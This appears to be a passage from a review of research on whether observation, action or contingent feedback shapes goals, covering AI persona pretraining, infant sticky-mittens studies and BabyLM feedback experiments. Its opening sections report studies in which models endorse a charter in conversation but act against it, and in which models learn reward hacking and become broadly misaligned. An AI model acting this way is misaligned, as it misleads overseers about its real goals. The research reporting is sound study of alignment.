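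In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments from an assistant's point of view into about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments were based on a written set of values and labelled as coming from an assistant. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on conversations in the same voice. In moral dilemmas unlike anything targeted in training, their 3-billion-parameter model chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than one trained without the comments.

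The benefit on these dilemmas depended on fine-tuning in the matching voice. After fine-tuning on ordinary answers to the same prompts, the model's choices did not reflect the values from pretraining. In another test, Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the written values. The model still cited such an article 21% as often as with the full data, while a model trained without the comments never did. Some knowledge from pretraining therefore reached the assistant's normal answers without a demonstration, though citing a value does not show that the model acts on it.

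The two studies had different results on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last 1% of pretraining. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had the documents throughout. Minder and colleagues found that comments added only at the end did little to improve results on the dilemmas. Starting early gave an advantage of about 4 points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger one. The studies used different texts and tests, and Tice and colleagues' documents were closer to the scenarios in their evaluation, so the results don't show which stage matters most in general.

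A model can pick up preferences from text that isn't about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 4,000 stories about people helping each other. In some versions, the helpers' body language suggested that they liked or disliked working on spreadsheets, but they never said so and always gave good advice. When then asked to choose between a spreadsheet task and one that involved comforting someone, the model chose the spreadsheet with a probability of 66% if the helpers had seemed to like spreadsheets, 16% if they had seemed to dislike them, and 43% after neutral stories. Its choices between logic puzzles and finding comforting films or books shifted in a similar way, although the stories mentioned neither.

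The model had inferred a preference from descriptions of someone else and expressed it as its own. It did this more often with some characters than with others. In another experiment, helpful and dismissive characters had different odd habits, such as suddenly talking about bees. The model showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When the researchers prompted it to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. It had learned both habits, and the prompt determined which one appeared.

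Text may also change the goals a model attributes to its users. *Social Priors* (2026) argues that descriptions of how people use AI could affect how much models trust and cooperate with users. Later models will train on descriptions of those interactions, so models' expectations of users could become self-fulfilling.

### Endorsing a goal and acting against it

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) separated what a model knows about a goal from what it does. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses one of five ships for each trading run. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair-trading rules, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit both meant choosing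 the same ship.

When the researchers tested the largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, on decisions where the two goals conflicted, it usually followed the goal it had read about. It chose the charter's ship 90% of the time after reading about the charter, and the most profitable ship 92% of the time after reading about profit. The model that had read about the charter also kept choosing the charter's ship as the extra cost rose. This consistency is better evidence of pursuing a goal than a single answer to a dilemma. The documents resolved an ambiguity in the examples, much as the explanations did for Lampinen and colleagues' agents.

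Then the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with decisions that favoured profit over the charter. The model trained on text about the charter followed it only 13% of the time, and became more likely to abandon it as the cost rose. But in ordinary conversation it recalled the rules as well as before and endorsed them about as often. Someone who only talked to the two versions of the model would probably not have noticed the difference.

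The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In one test, the example decisions covered only five of the charter's seven rules. Documents covering the other two raised the largest model's compliance with them from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described these two rules without showing any AI system following them.

These results give some reason to doubt that a model will reliably behave like a character it has read about. They don't fully support Sutton either, because the 164 examples that changed the model's behaviour were observational data with no reward attached. Those few examples of what to do in the task had more effect than a large amount of text about what a good dispatcher wants.

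Reward also weakened the documents' influence. In a smaller model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after training on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing first, it often considered ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the profitable ship. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap with documents that presented exploiting flaws in a reward as acceptable. Their models spoke favourably of the practice but still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it.

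## Do infants need to act in order to understand other people's goals?

Infants, like language models, take in a lot of other people's behaviour before they can do much themselves. Most start to reach for objects and pick them up at four or five months. Psychologists disagree about whether younger infants can already attribute goals to people who reach for things or must first pursue such goals themselves.

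### One hand, two toys

Much of the evidence comes from a test that the psychologist Amanda Woodward published in 1998. An infant watches a person reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The person repeats the reach until the infant looks for only about half as long as at the start. The toys then swap places. In some trials the person reaches left again and gets the ball, and in others the person reaches right and gets the bear.

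Infants tend to look longer when they notice that something important has changed. Reaching left for the ball repeats the old movement but ends at a new toy, while reaching right for the bear is a new movement that ends at the old toy. If the infant looks longer at the reach for the ball, researchers take this as a sign that she had attributed to the person the goal of getting the bear. If she looks equally long at both, she may have attributed no goal or been unsure which goal the person had.

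Woodward's six- and nine-month-olds looked longer at the reach for the new toy, but three-month-olds usually don't. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, place the change at about five months, around the time infants learn to grasp. Infants also begin to anticipate other people's actions at around the age they start to perform them. In one experiment they describe, six-month-olds looked ahead to the object a hand was about to reach, but four-month-olds, who couldn't grasp, didn't. In another, infants anticipated the target of a pincer grip only from eight months, when they were beginning to use that grip themselves.

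Age is a confounder in these comparisons, because a more mature brain could improve both skills. To find out whether acting helps infants understand other people's goals, researchers have to give some infants experience of acting earlier than they would normally get it.

### Three minutes in sticky mittens

Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005), in *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, put Velcro mittens on 30 three-month-olds and gave them a small bear and ball that stuck to the mittens. An infant could now pick up a toy by swiping at it. The data were interactive because the toy moved only when the infant touched it. Half the infants played with the toys this way for 200 seconds before Woodward's test, and the other half did so afterwards. The actor in the test also wore a mitten and reached for larger versions of the same toys.

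Of the 15 infants who wore the mittens first, 11 looked longer at the reach for the new toy, compared with 4 of the 15 who took the test first. Among the infants who wore the mittens first, those who had spent more time looking at a toy while touching it responded more strongly in the test (a correlation of 0.57). Total time spent looking at the toys did not reliably correlate with the response.

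The infants also seem to have pursued the toys, at least some of the time. On average, they looked at a toy and then touched it 9.5 times, and touched it before looking 5.9 times. But an infant who moves a toy also sees a mitten move a toy, and might have learned from that sight alone. Sommerville and colleagues pointed out that if the infants had only learned what mittens do to toys, watching somebody else should have worked as well.

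Gerson and Woodward tested this in *Learning from their own actions* (2014), using a yoked control. They gave an active group of 30 infants, aged about three and a half months, three minutes with the mittens. Another 30 infants each watched an experimenter in a mitten move the toys for at least as long as a matched infant in the active group had handled them. In Woodward's test, the active infants looked 5.5 seconds longer at the reach for the new toy. The observers showed no reliable preference, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

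Acting therefore seems to have helped, but the two groups' experiences also differed in other ways. The observers watched for longer, an average of 66 seconds against 50, but typically saw the mitten touch a toy three times, compared with six or seven in the active group. They also saw all the activity in one block, performed by an adult's hand. The Atari-playing networks described earlier allowed a stricter comparison, because the passive twin trained on exactly the same data.

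In a second study, *The joint role of trained, untrained, and observed actions* (2014), Gerson and Woodward compared active training and observation each with no extra training. They again concluded that acting was uniquely informative, but their results suggested that what infants learn from watching may depend on how much they already do with their hands. The advantage of acting also appears later in infancy. In an earlier experiment that Gerson and Woodward describe, ten-month-olds who had practised pulling a toy closer with a cane could then recognise another person's goal when she used the cane, while infants who had only watched the training could not.

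### Expecting the short way round

An observer who knows what someone wants can also predict how she will get it. A person has to reach over a wall to get a ball behind it, but once the wall is gone, we expect her to reach straight for the ball. Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), in *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, tested whether three-month-olds expect this too.

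In the first three experiments, 20 infants wore sticky Velcro mittens while playing with a ball and a bear, 20 wore mittens without Velcro, and 20 had no training. All then watched videos of a person in a mitten reaching over a barrier for the ball. After the barrier disappeared, the person either reached straight for the ball or repeated the arched movement, which was now a detour. Only the infants who had worn sticky mittens looked longer at the detour.

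Skerry and colleagues repeated this result with 26 more infants. They also trained another 26 in the same way but showed them videos in which the barrier stood behind the ball, so the arched reach was never necessary. These infants had no preference between the two reaches at the end, so the effect didn't come from a general interest in arched movements or from how little those movements resembled the infants' own.

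The training included no barriers, so three minutes of grabbing toys from an open table could hardly have taught the infants that people reach around obstacles and otherwise take the direct route. Skerry and colleagues concluded that the infants already had this expectation but couldn't apply it until they knew the person's goal. The mittens may have taught them that a hand can move an object by touching it, or that objects are likely goals. On this account, the infants already had the concept of a goal, and acting gave them information about a particular one. Skerry and colleagues couldn't rule out that the infants had learned from their own earlier movements to expect direct reaches, but thought it unlikely because infants of this age can do so little.

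If the infants only lacked information, it should be possible to provide it without mittens. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, tried this with 152 untrained three-month-olds. They suspected that picking things up is confusing to watch, because an observer can't see an object's weight or the force of a grip, so they filmed a person in a glove who reached over a barrier and merely touched a ball, which lit up and made a sound.

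After the barrier disappeared, infants looked at the detour for 15.4 seconds on average and at the direct reach for 12.4. When the barrier had been behind the ball from the start, they looked slightly longer at the direct reach. When the hand stopped two centimetres short of the ball and the light came on half a second later, they had no preference. In a preregistered replication with 52 infants (the methods and analysis were fixed in advance), the averages when the hand touched the ball were 12.2 seconds for the detour and 7.8 for the direct reach. With the gap and delay, there was again no reliable difference.

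Infants can therefore respond to the efficiency of a reach before they learn to reach, as long as they can see the reach change something. When the person picked the ball up instead, infants showed only a small preference if her hand was bare and no reliable preference if she wore a glove.

Liu and colleagues suggest that sticky mittens help because they turn picking up an object, which is hard to understand, into simply making something happen by touching it. They also acknowledge that the looking times may instead reflect infants noticing that an object had vanished from the hand's familiar path, without judging the path inefficient. Even if so, infants noticed this only when the person's touch appeared to cause the light.

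### A toy or a place?

Liu and colleagues used only one object, so their results don't show whether untrained infants can tell which of two toys a person wants. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) identifies an ambiguity in Woodward's test. A person who keeps reaching for a bear on the left may want the bear, or she may want to touch that spot. As with inferring rewards from behaviour, the same actions fit more than one goal.

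Older infants may pass the test because they expect people to reach for things rather than places. We can put this into numbers. Suppose an infant considers two possible goals, the bear and the spot on the left, and expects people to act on their goal 90% of the time. However often the person reaches for the bear on the left, both goals predict it equally well, so the infant's initial opinion doesn't change. After the toys swap places, an infant who started out 90% sure of the bear expects a reach for it with probability

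0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and a reach for the ball should surprise her. An infant who started out at 50% expects either reach with probability 0.5, and should look equally long at both.

If this is right, varied reaches should help the younger infant. Suppose the bear moves and the person's hand follows it. The probability that she wants the bear then becomes

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

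A single informative reach would bring the three-month-old to the older infant's starting point. If the person instead kept reaching to the same spot, whatever was there, the three-month-old would conclude just as quickly that the person wanted the spot.

Woo and colleagues tested this in five experiments with three-month-olds who had no training. The reported total of 117 participants counts 21 infants twice, because they took part in both of the last two experiments. As in the 2019 study, the objects changed colour and a bell rang when the actor touched one. The table gives average looking times.

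| What infants saw repeatedly | Then: contact with a different object | Then: contact in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| A reach for one object in one place | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| Reaches for one object in two places | 13.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Reaches to one place for two objects | 7.3 s | 13.2 s |
| The same, but the actor later moved and reached along new paths | 9.3 s | 15.0 s |
| A hand falling on one object in two places | 11.4 s | 11.6 s |

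When an actor kept reaching for the same object wherever it was, infants looked longer if he switched to a different one. When he kept reaching to the same place, they looked longer if he reached somewhere else, even if he had moved to a new seat and all his movements were new. They learned this within one session, from no more than 14 reaches.

The last experiment tested whether infants were thinking about goals or only about what the hand touched. The actor's arm dropped passively, the back of his hand landed on the object, and he looked away throughout. Infants then showed no preference, although the hand had touched the same object every time and the object had lit up. Since the experiment changed the actor's gaze, movement and hand position all at once, it doesn't show which of these mattered to the infants.

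Looking times also varied widely between infants, and the procedure changed after the first experiment, which Woo and colleagues ran in the laboratory. Because of the pandemic, they ran the other four over video calls, with different objects and a new setting. They also changed how they repeated the reaches, but their additional analyses suggested that this hadn't affected the results. The place results are especially hard to explain by the infants' own experience, because infants who used mittens to pick up toys would, if anything, learn that people reach for toys.

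### What do the mittens teach?

Acting could still teach infants a general lesson about goals, even if they can also learn it in other ways, but the mitten training seems to have taught them something much more specific. Liu and colleagues point out that trained infants attributed goals only when the actor wore the same kind of mitten and touched the same toys. Infants who had learned that people reach for what they want should be able to apply this to bare hands and unfamiliar toys. The trained infants may instead have learned, for example, that this mitten moves this bear.

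Yet the trained infants in the barrier experiments went well beyond their training, since they had never had to reach over anything. If they had learned a new concept from the mittens, they should have been able to apply it to new toys, and if they had learned only about particular toys, the training shouldn't have helped them with barriers. Both results make more sense if the infants already understood something about goals and learned a missing detail from the mittens.

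The evidence that infants' learning doesn't transfer to new toys is inconclusive. Gerson and Woodward trained 30 infants with a block and a smiley face, then tested them with the bear and ball. These infants showed no reliable preference, but their responses also didn't differ reliably from those of infants who had trained with the bear and ball (p = 0.14), so the effect may have been smaller rather than absent. Young infants also tend to remember things best in the setting where they learned them, so poor transfer after three minutes of training may reflect limits on their memory more than limits on what they can learn by acting. Gerson and Woodward suggest that infants might learn more broadly with longer training or practice with more toys.

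Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed 17 studies that followed the original mittens experiment of 2002. They found strong support for the claim that the mittens change how infants perceive other people's actions, and counted six independent studies in its favour. One of the six, by Liu and colleagues, didn't train any infants. The other five found an effect of training. One of these measured brain activity and found that, after training, four-month-olds responded more strongly to a hand reaching towards an object than to one reaching away, a pattern that usually appears at five or six months.

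Woodward or Sommerville took part in four of those five studies. The fifth, by Skerry and colleagues, is a useful check because one of its authors, Spelke, has since argued that infants understand goals before they can reach. Researchers on both sides have found that the mittens work, but they disagree about why.

The evidence that mittens improve infants' own reaching is much less consistent. Van den Berg and Gredebäck found five studies with independent data. Two reported an immediate improvement, one reported a delayed improvement and two reported none. In some of the studies that reported improvements, the infants with sticky mittens were already reaching more than the other infants before training. In *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022), 96 Swedish three-month-olds had either two weeks of daily mittens training, two weeks of watching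 or no training. The mittens training did not help infants reach successfully.

This is puzzling if infants understand reaching better because they have become better at it, but less so if acting helps by giving them useful information. Infants handle toys more while wearing the mittens, and most tests of goal attribution came straight after a session of about three minutes. Moving a toy could teach an infant what a hand can do without improving her aim the following week.

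The idea that the concept of a goal comes from acting faces a further difficulty. When an infant moves her arm, she gets sights, sounds and the feeling of movement. Woo and colleagues repeat an older objection that it is unclear how she could recognise any of this as the pursuit of a goal without already having some idea of what a goal is. Robson and Kuhlmeier note that infants also attribute goals to non-human agents and to people making movements that are impossible for a human body. Those who think the concept comes from acting can reply that infants begin with their own actions and extend the idea by analogy. This reply works for infants who can already reach, but not for the three-month-olds who learned about objects and places from videos.

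On balance, infants can treat a reach as having a goal without having reached for things themselves, but acting seems to help them work out which goal a person has. Well-chosen observations can help in the same way. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that people rely on shared assumptions to interpret one another. Three-month-olds seem to expect people to act efficiently but have few expectations about what people reach for. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants learn that people cause changes from three months of watching them, or begin to understand this before birth.

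These infants have also interacted with people, not only watched them. Adults pick them up, feed them and dress them, and by two months infants adjust their posture when their mother is about to lift them. Robson and Kuhlmeier argue that researchers have paid too little attention to this participation. They cite an experiment in which 14-month-olds recognised a person's goal better after interacting with her directly than after watching her interact with someone else. By three months, even an infant who has never grasped a toy has cried and moved and seen how people respond.

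## Does a responsive partner help children and small language models learn?

An infant who babbles or points usually gets a reply that depends on what she did. To test whether these contingent replies help children learn, researchers have replaced the responsive person with a recording or mistimed the replies. They have also given feedback to language models trained on about as many words as a child hears, because they can switch each kind of feedback on or off. Most of these experiments measure the learning of speech sounds, words or grammar. They are relevant to goals mainly because a child learning a word often has to work out what the speaker means by it.

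### Mandarin from a person and from a recording

Young infants can distinguish speech sounds in any language, but between 6 and 12 months they become much worse at distinguishing sounds their own language doesn't use. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tried to reverse this decline in American nine-month-olds who heard only English at home. Over four weeks, one group attended twelve 25-minute sessions in which Mandarin speakers read to them and played with toys. A control group had similar sessions in English. Of the 32 infants who started, 21 finished.

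The researchers then played one Mandarin syllable repeatedly and trained the infants to turn their heads when it changed to a similar one. The Mandarin group responded correctly 65.7% of the time and the English group 56.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference is large, about 1.2 standard deviations, but the groups had only 10 and 11 infants. The Mandarin group did about as well as infants of a similar age who had grown up in Taiwan.

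In a second experiment with another 32 American infants, half watched DVDs of the same speakers and materials and half heard only the sound. Neither group showed any learning.

This doesn't show that contingent responses made the difference. The live speakers could respond to the infants, but they were also in the room with real toys, made frequent eye contact and used each infant's name. Blakemore (2010), in *The Developing Social Brain*, suggests three possible explanations: a live person may make infants more attentive and alert, adjust the teaching to each infant, or look at and point to the things she is talking about. Of these, only adjusting the teaching requires responding to the infant.

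Kuhl later proposed that social interaction acts as a gate for language learning. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* explains that, on this account, infants learn statistical patterns in speech, while a partner guides their attention and provides the right information at the right time. In a later study, infants who engaged more with Spanish speakers were better at telling Spanish sounds apart afterwards, but they may have been quicker learners anyway.

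Infants can learn some perceptual distinctions from recordings, without a live partner. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites a study in which three weeks of daily videos restored infants' sensitivity to differences between faces of another race. In another, 12-month-olds regained their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms by listening to a CD at home.

### Replies to babbling

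*Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* (Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe, 2022) describes an experiment in which Goldstein and Schwade tested the timing of replies more directly, with nine-month-olds. Some mothers replied to babbling with a clear, speech-like vowel, and others with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. In a comparison condition, infants heard such replies out of time with their babbling.

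Infants who got well-timed replies began to make more of the kind of sound they heard, whether vowels or consonant–vowel syllables. Infants who got mistimed replies did not, so hearing the sounds wasn't enough. The infants could probably make these sounds already, and the replies changed how often they made them. However, Keren‐Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues (2021), in *Did I just do that?*, cite a study by Fagan and Doveikis that found no evidence that adult speech makes infants' vocalisations more mature.

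Keren‐Portnoy and colleagues tested whether infants would respond to contingency without a social partner. They showed 30 infants, aged about six and a half months, a tablet that stayed black until the infant made a sound. A coloured shape then appeared, moved for as long as the sound lasted, and grew when the sound got louder. Another 30 infants, the yoked controls, each watched a recording of the shapes that one infant in the first group had produced.

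The planned comparison found no difference in how much the two groups vocalised over five minutes (p = 0.90), after adjusting for how much they had vocalised while playing alone. But infants who controlled the shapes made 64% of their sounds in the second half of the session, compared with 48% for the yoked infants. This suggests that they learned that their voices controlled the shapes. The researchers chose this second comparison after looking at the data from ten infants, but the result was similar without those ten.

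Adults were also present in both groups. In the ten sessions per group that the researchers filmed with a wide-angle camera, infants who controlled the shapes looked at the faces of the experimenter and the person filming for an average of 39 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for the yoked infants. The researchers found no sign that the experimenter had encouraged one group more, but they couldn't rule out every social difference.

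### A partner on a screen

With video chat, researchers can keep the screen and vary whether the person on it responds. Such experiments are unusual. *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning* points out that the faces in most screen studies almost never adapt to what the infant does.

Roseberry and colleagues (2014) taught children aged 24 to 30 months four invented verbs, such as "meeping" for a turning action. Some children learned from an experimenter in the room, some learned from an experimenter on video chat, and the rest, the yoked controls, watched a recording of the experimenter's video chat with another child (Lovato and Waxman, 2016, *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens*). In the test, children saw two actions side by side and heard one of the verbs. Those taught in person or by video chat looked longer at the matching action, with no significant difference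 between the two groups. The yoked controls showed no sign of learning. The researchers concluded that responsiveness was the key, even through a screen, according to Temple University's *Children learn best during real-time interaction, new study finds*.

This is better evidence for contingency than the Mandarin experiment, since the video-chat and yoked groups both saw a person on a screen. But the yoked children watched someone talk to another child and react to things they hadn't done themselves. They may have stopped expecting the speaker's words to concern them, in which case the experiment partly measured the harm done by mismatched replies. Infants do seem to form such expectations. *Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018) cites several studies in which infants who first saw an unresponsive person on video then reacted less to someone who tried to interact with them over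 a live link.

Children show a similar pattern when they have to find a hidden toy. In a study that Lovato and Waxman describe, two-year-olds found the toy 77% of the time if they had accompanied the experimenter while she hid it, and 27% if they had watched her on video. In a second experiment, every child watched the hiding on video. They found the toy 65% of the time if the experimenter had first played with them through the screen for five minutes and kept interacting with them, and 35% if they had watched a recording of her playing with another child.

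A computer that responds to children's actions can also help them learn. Lovato and Waxman describe a hide-and-seek game in which children aged two and a half and three pressed a space bar to reveal where characters were hiding. They were better at finding the characters in a real room than children who only watched the game. But children who watched the hiding through a one-way mirror did just as well as those who pressed the bar, so children didn't need to act when they could see the real events.

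In another experiment, children watched a video on a tablet that named an object. Those aged 24 to 30 months learned the name only if they had to touch the box that held the object. Touching anywhere on the screen to continue the video didn't help. Children aged 30 to 36 months learned the name even if they only watched. Touching the box may have helped the younger children by directing their attention to the object.

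### When responding is not enough

Troseth and colleagues varied a speaker's responsiveness and physical presence separately, with 88 children aged about 24 months and 88 aged about 30 months. The speaker held up two unfamiliar objects, then put one in an opaque bucket and the other in a clear bin. She said "I see a modi!" only when looking into the bucket, and made a similar remark without naming anything when looking into the bin. The child therefore had to follow her gaze to the hidden object and ignore the visible one.

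The responsive speakers used the child's name, made eye contact and paused if the child got distracted. The unresponsive ones smiled at set times and kept talking whatever the child did. Afterwards, another researcher asked the child four times to pick the modi, so guessing would give an average score of 2. The table shows the average for each group of 22 children.

| Speaker | 24 months | 30 months |
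|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64 | 3.09 |
| In the room, unresponsive | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| On video, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On video, unresponsive | 2.18 | 2.00 |

Only three groups scored reliably above chance: 24- and 30-month-olds with a responsive speaker in the room, and 30-month-olds with an unresponsive speaker in the room. At 30 months, children scored about 0.75 points higher when the speaker was in the room, a modest effect (partial eta squared 0.064), but responsiveness made no reliable difference. At 24 months, only the children with a responsive speaker in the room scored reliably above chance, but no difference between the conditions was reliable, so we can't conclude that children this age needed a responsive speaker.

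Responsive speakers had a small advantage at both ages, averaging about 0.35 points, though the study was too small to tell whether this was due to chance. Responding on screen was not sufficient in this task, but the results don't rule out a modest benefit.

Attention doesn't explain these results well. On average, every group watched at least 82% of the demonstration, and children who watched more were not reliably better at picking the modi. Being in the same room helped the older children, but that may be because children who saw the objects on a screen also had to match flat images to real things. Roseberry and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the verbs on video. The children in their study also heard each verb 12 times, while "modi" was said only four times.

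Troseth and colleagues favour an explanation based on relevance. Most of the children regularly watched television, where people don't talk about what is happening in the viewer's home, so the children may have learned to treat speech from a screen as irrelevant. Relevance can affect word learning without any change in responsiveness. In one study they cite, preschool children learned a toy's name if they heard that the toy came from a local shop and was for local children, but not if they heard that it came from a faraway country and was for children there.

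This could explain why the responsive video worked in the hidden-toy study. The woman on the screen had asked about the child's life and told the child to look for a sticker under her chair, which showed that the woman knew about the child's surroundings. In the modi study, the speaker only used the child's name and waited for her attention. On this account, contingent responses help when they show a child that someone's words apply to her situation, and she might also learn this in other ways. In two other studies, toddlers were more likely to learn words from video chat when an adult beside them had shown them how to respond to the person on the screen.

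### A language challenge with a teacher

In everyday life, children get many kinds of response at once, and it would be unethical to withhold most of them for years. Researchers can withhold responses from language models. BabyLM is an annual competition to train models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a person hears while growing up. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *BabyLM Turns 3*, introduced a track in which the competing model can learn from another model that acts as its teacher.

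The teacher's words count towards the 100-million-word limit, and the learner can't generate more than 100 million words during training. The teacher can correct or score the learner's text, but can't give the learner the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. This stops the learner from copying information that no human teacher could provide.

The organisers supplied two examples. In the first, a reward model trained on conversations between children and caregivers predicts whether a caregiver's response to an utterance would show that they hadn't understood it, and the learner gets a reward for avoiding such responses. In the second, the learner completes a passage, a much larger model corrects the completion, and the learner then trains to prefer the corrected version to its own.

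*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. The model gave a child's actual reply a higher probability than a random one 64.3% of the time. Direct preference optimisation on 18,000 such pairs raised this score to 68.4% on new pairs. When a larger language model wrote the preferred replies, the score rose only to 64.9%.

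They also tried reinforcement learning on the model's own replies, with four different rewards. The first measured how many words a reply shared with a larger model's answer, and the second measured how similar the two were in meaning. The third was a rating from another model, and the fourth was based on the probability the larger model assigned to the reply. All four lowered the score slightly, to between 60.6% and 63.7%. These rewards responded to the learner's outputs, whereas the method that worked used observational data from old conversations.

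The rewards were crude substitutes for a caregiver, so this doesn't show that responses are useless. A good reply could score badly just because it differed from the larger model's answer. Training was also sometimes unstable, and the researchers hadn't searched extensively for the best settings.

None of these methods improved the model's grammar on BLiMP or Zorro, two sets of minimal pairs. The sentences in each pair differ only slightly, such as "the dogs run" and "the dogs runs", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The organisers' model that learned from corrections scored 72.2% on BLiMP, compared with 56.1% for Padovani and colleagues' model before feedback. But the organisers' model had also trained on the full BabyLM data, so the gap doesn't measure the value of corrections.

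Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, tried to improve whole conversations. Before feedback, their small model answered a question about what it liked to do in summer with "What's the matter?" A larger model rewrote its replies, and they trained the small model to prefer the rewrites. Its replies became more grammatical and cohesive, but human judges still found the conversations lacking in appropriateness and coherence.

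Its best version scored 75.7% on BLiMP, compared with 70.5% for the base model. Versions that had trained on longer stretches of text scored only about 56% after feedback, so some of the difference may come from the original training.

### Which caregiver responses improve grammar?

Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, separated the kinds of response that children normally receive together. In a first, purely observational stage, they trained small models on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words of caregivers' speech, leaving out everything the children said.

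The researchers then trained reward models on recorded conversations. Each reward model read a child's utterance and predicted one feature of the caregiver's next response:

- **Communicative feedback** is a sign of whether the caregiver understood, such as "okay" or "huh?"
- **Structural alignment** means reusing the child's sentence structure, possibly with different words.
- **Semantic contingency** means staying close to the child's meaning.
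- **Affective feedback** is warmth or approval, such as "that's amazing!"

All four can be contingent responses, but "semantic contingency" here measures only how similar in meaning the child's and caregiver's sentences are. The researchers measured structural alignment by comparing pairs of adjacent parts of speech. If a child says "he eats" and her father replies "she sleeps too", both sentences contain a pronoun followed by a verb, and the father's also contains a verb followed by an adverb. The sentences share one pair out of a maximum of two, so the alignment score is 0.5, even though they have no words in common.

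In the last stage, the language model was trained by reinforcement learning with one of these reward models. Another program then classified samples of the language model's output as grammatical or ungrammatical. The table shows the estimated change in the probability of a grammatical utterance, compared with the same model before reinforcement learning. It leaves out the models trained on 100,000 words, whose results were much noisier.

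| What the reward favoured | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| Semantic contingency | −0.092 | −0.061 |
| Affective feedback | −0.038 | −0.031 |
| Communicative feedback overall | +0.033 | +0.024 (not significant) |
| Acknowledgements only | +0.017 (not significant) | +0.017 (not significant) |
| Avoiding clarification requests only | +0.050 | +0.031 |

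An increase of 0.077 means about eight more grammatical utterances per hundred. Liu and colleagues explain that caregivers speak grammatically, so they are more likely to reuse a child's structure if it is well formed. Rewarding structures that caregivers reuse therefore favours grammatical ones, even if no caregiver intends to teach grammar.

The harm from semantic contingency may have a similar explanation. If a child says "he a lion", a caregiver may answer "yes, he's a lion". The reply corrects the grammar but keeps the meaning, so the reward model learns to give the faulty sentence a high score. A child who heard the reply could compare the two sentences, but the language model received only the score. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation.

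The rewards that reduced grammaticality may help with other parts of language. Models that learned from affective feedback produced longer utterances, and those that learned from semantic contingency used more content words. The drop in grammaticality is unlikely to be due only to longer utterances leaving more room for mistakes, because the analysis accounted for length.

None of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved performance on BLiMP or Zorro. The models may have learned to produce safer sentences without learning general grammatical rules. The tests may also have missed what the models learned, because they cover only some of the mistakes that children make. A reward model trained directly on sentences from these tests did improve scores, so the method can work if the reward is precise enough.

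### Learning what someone means

A child can learn many features of language without learning what a speaker is trying to communicate. For example, an infant can tell two Mandarin syllables apart, or make more vowel sounds after her mother makes them, without knowing what the speaker wanted.

The modi task requires the child to attribute an intention to the speaker, because the child has to work out which object the speaker is referring to. The 30-month-olds could do this even when a speaker in the room ignored their reactions. Children of that age also learn words by overhearing conversations, both in person and on video. They can therefore work out some communicative intentions from observational data, at least after two and a half years of interacting with people.

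Contingent responses can still provide information that is hard to get by listening. Suppose a child says "ba" because she wants a ball, and her father hands her a banana. She can find out how he interpreted the word by comparing what he did with what she wanted. If he asks "the ball or the banana?", she also learns which distinction she needs to make clearer. Someone who overhears them gets the same words but may not know what the child wanted.

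Liu and colleagues' models had no such opportunity. A reward model scored only the words of an utterance, so "he is a turtle" would get the same score whether the speaker was looking at a turtle or a spoon. The language model wasn't trying to communicate about either object, and it had no listener who could misunderstand it. Its training could make it pursue a higher score without requiring it to attribute a goal to a caregiver. The published samples from the model that learned to avoid clarification requests include "i don't know" and "mhm, it is", which may rarely prompt a "what?" because they convey so little.

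An experiment by Stöpler and colleagues, described by Padovani and colleagues, came closer to communication. One model read a passage and summarised it for another, which had to answer a question using only the summary. The first model got a reward if the answer was right. This changed its summaries but didn't improve its scores on language benchmarks, which don't measure whether it had learned what a listener needs to know.

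A more direct test would give one group replies contingent on what they said, and a yoked group the same replies but not matched to what they said. Both groups would then hear a new speaker make a request that fits two intentions, such as "can you pass me that?" with two objects in reach. Her earlier actions would show which object she needed. If the first group chose the right object more often, contingent replies would have taught them something about intentions beyond the words they had practised.

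## What does preference training gain from the model's own outputs and from users' replies?

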